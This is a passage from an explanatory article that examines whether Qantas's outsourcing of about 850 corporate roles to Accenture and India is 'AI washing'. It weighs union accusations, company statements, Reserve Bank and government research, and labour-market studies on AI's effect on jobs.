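Definitions also differ on what a company must have attributed to AI. Jose and Chen, who reported the accusation for Reuters, apply the term to layoffs. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026), a study of the job market, also applies it to restructuring and hiring freezes. The accusation is easier to make against Qantas under the wider definition, because Hudson gave AI as a leading reason for restructuring the corporate functions but does not seem to have said that AI had made the 850 roles unnecessary.

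### The critics' case

The ASU accused Qantas of "using AI to launder their cuts to Australian jobs". Melissa Donnelly, secretary of the Australian Council of Trade Unions (ACTU), the national union federation, was more careful, telling Reuters that unions were worried about "the risk of companies using AI simply as a cover" for job cuts. Unions argue that lower-paid workers overseas, not AI, are replacing Australian staff.

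Uri Gal, the business professor who asked why the work has to go to other people first, said a company that cuts jobs to save money may face criticism, but one that presents the same cuts as an AI transformation "can appear innovative and forward-looking". He thought Qantas was using AI to justify a restructure before the technology had produced any gains.

There is a good case for calling the Qantas cuts "AI washing". People will do the transferred work, Qantas has set no date for automating it, and the airline had an obvious financial reason to move it.

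Barbara Pocock, a senator for the Greens, also accused big companies of AI washing, but her argument is harder to follow. In a longer statement, published in CPA's *Greens slam Qantas job cuts* (2026), an article in the newspaper of the Communist Party of Australia, she twice refers to "AI-driven job cuts" and says corporations are "hiding behind claims of cost savings". If AI is driving the cuts, Qantas is not AI washing, and a company can hardly use AI to hide a cost motive while citing that motive as its excuse. Pocock's main point seems to be that profitable companies should share the gains from AI with their workers, which is reasonable whether or not Qantas has exaggerated the role of AI.

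The ASU also appears to believe that AI plays a part at Qantas. According to *Union sends 'please explain' letter to Qantas over AI strategy* (Nelson, 2026), Scott Cowen wrote to Hudson in May that the airline's use of AI was "not speculative" and was already changing its workforce. In a statement about the letter, Cowen also worried that AI would become a "high-tech smokescreen" for job cuts. On the day of the Accenture announcement, he told Information Age that AI was "having a huge impact on workers across the country". The union's accusation is therefore best understood as being about how Qantas presents the job cuts.

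### What Qantas actually claimed

Qantas's best defence is that it disclosed the offshoring it is accused of hiding. It named India as the main location in its announcement and said that automation would come later, so readers could see that people at Accenture would do the work first.

Other companies have made much bolder claims about AI. The logistics software company WiseTech told the Australian stock exchange in February that its AI and efficiency programme could eliminate about 2,000 positions worldwide, according to EconoTimes' *Qantas Says Accenture Deal Is Expected to Affect About 850 Roles* (2026). The first cuts could remove up to half of some teams. If WiseTech then hired hundreds of people in a cheaper country to do the same work, it would have to justify its claim. Qantas made no such claim about its 850 roles.

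Some of the emphasis on AI also came from the press. Information Age called the plan an "AI overhaul" in its headline, and Jose and Chen described it as "AI-driven" in the same story that reported the accusation of AI washing.

But Qantas deserves only limited credit for being open about India. Newspapers had been reporting since August that the jobs might go there, and the union was certain to ask. Hudson's email also encouraged the emphasis on AI. The New Daily wrote that Hudson had "blamed" the pace of AI for the cuts, which is a natural way to read an email that says a lot about AI but little about wages.

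When Reuters asked about the cuts, a Qantas spokesperson said the airline would consult unions and was focusing on redeployment, but did not respond to the concerns about AI washing. This is only weak evidence against Qantas, since companies often don't deny accusations because they don't want to repeat them.

### Does AI play any part?

Qantas was using AI in its offices before the Accenture deal. It had introduced an AI assistant for senior corporate teams and planned to manage its procurement contracts with AI to reduce "value leakage", according to iTnews' *Qantas is building a group-wide AI capability*. Value leakage usually means money a company loses by not enforcing the terms it negotiated. Procurement is one of the four departments in the first phase of the move to Accenture.

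Hudson also gave investors an example from operations in May. Three people spent four weeks building a tool that combines flight schedules, maintenance records, staff rosters and weather to predict each day's delays. Nelson reported that Hudson said the tool had improved on-time performance by three to four percentage points.

The example shows that Qantas can get real results from AI, but it also slightly weakens the case that the airline needs Accenture. If three employees could bring together that much data in a month, the old systems can't be an obstacle to everything. Qantas could fairly answer that predicting a delay only requires reading data, while paying a supplier also requires changing it.

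The claim that AI plays no part is therefore wrong, or at least very hard to defend. It would be true only if Qantas were pretending to want automation that could save it money and that Accenture will probably want too.

#### What AI can do in office work

AI's abilities also make the promise of later automation believable. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as the professionals who were paid to do them. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the test in *Remote Labor Index* (2025). Thirteen months later, in November 2026, the AI company Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that its model Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, roughly sixteen times as high.

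The projects include animation, architecture and product design, so they are closer to marketing than to payroll. An AI that fails at them might still be able to match an invoice to a purchase order, which is a much smaller task with clearer rules. Success at them also wouldn't show that an agent could find a delivery record in one of Qantas's old applications. The score is a good indicator of how quickly AI is improving, but Qantas can't use it to work out how many procurement clerks it will need in 2028.

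Companies' own results look much less impressive. In McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported that AI had any effect on their operating profit, the same share as before. This figure is about profit across the whole company, so a business could automate half of its accounts department without noticing much difference. A company could also report an effect without having cut any jobs.

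The gap between these two results partly supports Hudson. If AI is improving this quickly but most companies still see no effect on profit, something in the companies is probably holding it back, and badly connected software is a likely cause. That is a reason to modernise the systems, but not to move the work to India.

### Could future automation cause job cuts now?

AI could have caused these cuts even if it comes later, because companies often act on what they expect. A business that thinks it will need half as many clerks in three years has a reason to reorganise the department today.

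In late 2025 the Reserve Bank of Australia (RBA), the central bank, surveyed more than 100 medium and large companies. Just over half expected greater use of AI to reduce their headcount over the next three years, according to AAP's *The roles expected to be in hot demand from AI boom*. The bank's own account, *Technology Investment and AI* (2025), says firms expected the technology to save labour and raise productivity over the long term. Qantas has probably considered these effects too.

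An invented example shows when expected automation is enough to justify outsourcing. Suppose Qantas employs ten clerks at A$130,000 each, and Accenture charges the same for the work, so Qantas saves nothing from lower pay. Both companies expect AI to replace six of the ten. If Qantas keeps the work, it eventually makes six people redundant. If it outsources the work now, it makes all ten redundant. At A$74,000 each, the four extra redundancies cost A$296,000.

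Outsourcing is then worthwhile only if Accenture can automate the work sooner than Qantas could. Replacing six clerks saves A$780,000 a year, so Accenture would need to do it about five months sooner to cover the extra redundancy payments (296,000 ÷ 780,000 = 0.38 years). If Accenture kept half the savings, it would need to do it about nine months sooner. The example leaves out handover costs, but a specialist firm could plausibly automate the work that much sooner than an airline. Expected automation can therefore be a real reason to outsource, even with no labour cost gap.

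AI is a much worse reason to offshore the work, because Accenture could automate it just as quickly in Sydney. Cheaper labour also matters less as AI does more of the work, as the earlier savings example showed.

Executives also don't always act on their beliefs about AI. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* describes a randomised experiment in which other researchers showed employers evidence of how much white-collar work AI could automate. The employers had underestimated this and raised their estimates, but they did not change their hiring plans to match. They expected higher productivity instead. Qantas's executives may have reacted differently.

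AI may have contributed to Qantas's decision to outsource, but it doesn't explain the decision to send most of the work to India. Coles made a similar move without citing AI, which suggests that another cause could have been enough on its own.

### What studies of jobs and AI can show

Researchers have had trouble separating AI from other causes of job losses. Most compare occupations or companies rather than checking the reasons executives gave for individual job cuts, so their results offer only indirect evidence about any single announcement.

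The timing of the decline in AI-exposed jobs makes it hard to judge AI's role. *Attention Asymmetry in AI Layoff Discourse on X*, a 2026 paper on how people argue about AI layoffs online, cites a finding that early-career employment in these jobs has fallen by up to 16% since generative AI came into wide use. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* casts doubt on AI as the cause. It uses US unemployment insurance records to show that unemployment risk in these occupations began rising in early 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November. Interest rates were also rising at the time. A company that cut office jobs in 2023 could easily have blamed AI for a problem that began before its staff were using it.

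*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) compares heavy and light users of AI among the largest listed companies in the United States. Outside the technology sector, it finds only a weak link between a company's AI use and its number of employees. But several technology companies announced large cuts in the first quarter of 2026, including about 30,000 jobs at Oracle and 16,000 at Amazon. According to the study, almost all of the companies it lists gave AI-related restructuring as the main reason.

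The weak link doesn't prove that those companies were exaggerating. A company can cut accounts staff while hiring data engineers, and the effect of AI may take years to appear. Total headcount would be an especially poor guide at Qantas because of its operational hiring.

How employers usually adjust to AI may be a better clue. *Monitoring Early Effects of AI on the Labour Market* (Major 2026), a Reserve Bank staff note, summarises international research on young and entry-level workers in exposed occupations. The research mostly finds that these workers have more difficulty getting jobs, not that employers lay off more of them, which suggests that employers respond to AI mainly by hiring fewer people. Qantas's plan to move hundreds of existing roles to a supplier looks more like ordinary outsourcing, though a company with low staff turnover might have to wait a long time for a hiring freeze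 to have much effect.

### The Reserve Bank's findings

The Reserve Bank published Major's note on 9 November, the day before the Qantas announcement, though the views in it are Major's rather than the bank's. Major found "little evidence to date" that AI had materially disrupted the Australian labour market, but saw tentative signs of weaker outcomes in occupations more exposed to AI, particularly for younger workers.

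Sarah Hunter, the bank's assistant governor for economics, reached much the same conclusion in a speech that day. She said there were "tentative signs of adjustment", including fewer job advertisements in exposed occupations, according to MacroBusiness' *Is the RBA worried about AI and jobs* (2026). But the differences were modest and might have other causes. Most companies in regular contact with the bank said AI had not affected their headcount and did not expect it to do so in the next year. This is compatible with the 2025 survey, because that survey asked about the next three years.

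Researchers have rated each occupation by how many of its tasks AI could automate. Major compares what happened to the more and less exposed occupations after November 2022. Clerical and administrative workers are among the most exposed, so the results are relevant to the departments that Qantas is moving.

However, the ratings measure what AI could do in a job, not whether an employer uses it. Major warns that they may also reflect other changes in the same occupations, such as the spread of working from home. Offshoring presents a similar problem, because work that someone can do entirely on a computer is easier for AI to take over and easier to send to Bengaluru. If Qantas moved all 850 roles to India and never automated any of them, the Australian figures would still show a loss of jobs in AI-exposed occupations. So some of the tentative signs could be the result of offshoring.

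The plan is also far too small to show up in national unemployment figures. About 732,000 Australians were unemployed in September, a rate of 4.7%. If all 850 people lost their jobs and found no other work, the rate would rise by about 0.005 percentage points.

Businesses report something similar about hiring. In August, 82% told the Australian Bureau of Statistics that AI had not affected their job vacancies, and 4% said it had reduced them, according to Xinhua's *Two-thirds of Australian businesses expect no AI impact on job vacancies* (2026). Eight per cent expected a reduction over the next year. The survey did not cover existing jobs and presumably counted small businesses the same as large ones, so it is weak evidence about head offices.

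A weakening economy gives companies another reason to cut costs. Unemployment rose from 4.2% in February to 4.9% in October, according to MacroBusiness' *Labor market cracks, RBA done* (2026). The Reserve Bank had raised interest rates five times during the year, and anyone blaming AI for the rise in unemployment would first have to account for those increases.

### The government's response

The federal government has mostly been reassuring. In July the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) published its own study, *The AI and employment in Australia report*, which tests whether employment growth moved away from AI-exposed occupations after ChatGPT appeared. It found no broad upheaval, but the more exposed occupations had grown more slowly than others. It called the results "suggestive, not definitive".

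The slowdown was in clerical and administrative roles, while employment in software development rose by 25%, according to a summary by MLex (2026). Software developers are also among the most exposed workers on Major's list, so exposure alone doesn't reliably predict who loses a job. In a media release published by DEWR, the minister emphasised that AI was not causing large-scale job losses and that the labour market was still strong. But the study's data ended in February, and unemployment has risen noticeably since.

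In September the Treasury said that AI's effects on jobs had been limited so far but would accelerate, unevenly across industries, according to Grattan (2026) in *Can AI fix Australia's productivity flatline?*.

Asked about the Qantas cuts, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said AI was "an enormous opportunity and a major economic issue". A government spokesperson told Reuters that employers should train workers to use AI. Training would help staff whose jobs are changing, but an accounts clerk in Australia who becomes excellent at using AI still costs more than an equally capable clerk in Bengaluru. Neither addressed that problem in the remarks Reuters quoted.

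### Does talking about AI make the cuts look better?

Gal is right that Qantas had an incentive to emphasise AI. *Attention Asymmetry in AI Layoff Discourse on X* cites news reports that share prices often rise when companies present job cuts as part of an AI strategy. It also cites a report that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has acknowledged that technology executives often use AI as cover for layoffs they would have made anyway. This evidence is second-hand and mostly about technology companies. Qantas's own share price is weak evidence either way, because oil prices fell sharply on the same day.

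However, companies don't always have an incentive to blame AI for job cuts. In February, the ASU blamed AI for the 30 job cuts at Mascot and Qantas denied it, which Qantas would have had little reason to do if AI were always the more flattering explanation. The union did not say which AI tools it meant when a newspaper asked, according to Cyber Daily's *Qantas faces union backlash following allegations of AI replacing terminated staff* (2026). Qantas did not rule out that other technology was involved.

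Nine months later, Qantas and the union had almost swapped positions, with Qantas stressing AI and the union calling it an excuse. Both could be right each time, because the jobs were different. But each side also gave the account that suited it. For Qantas, it sounds cruel to tell 30 people that software has replaced them, but responsible to tell investors and 28,000 employees that the company is keeping up with AI.

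The contrast between the August slides and the November email is better evidence. Qantas told investors about a financial target in the slides, but its email to staff was mainly about AI and old systems, and mentioned efficiency only briefly.

It is fair to say that Qantas gave AI more prominence than its part in these cuts justified, and that this made the offshoring look better. The evidence does not show that Hudson or anyone else meant to mislead. Executives who have spent a year planning an AI strategy may sincerely see everything in the plan, including the team in India, as part of it. The ASU's word "launder" implies an intention to disguise the cuts, and proving that would take internal documents showing that Qantas decided to move the work for lower wages and chose the AI explanation afterwards.
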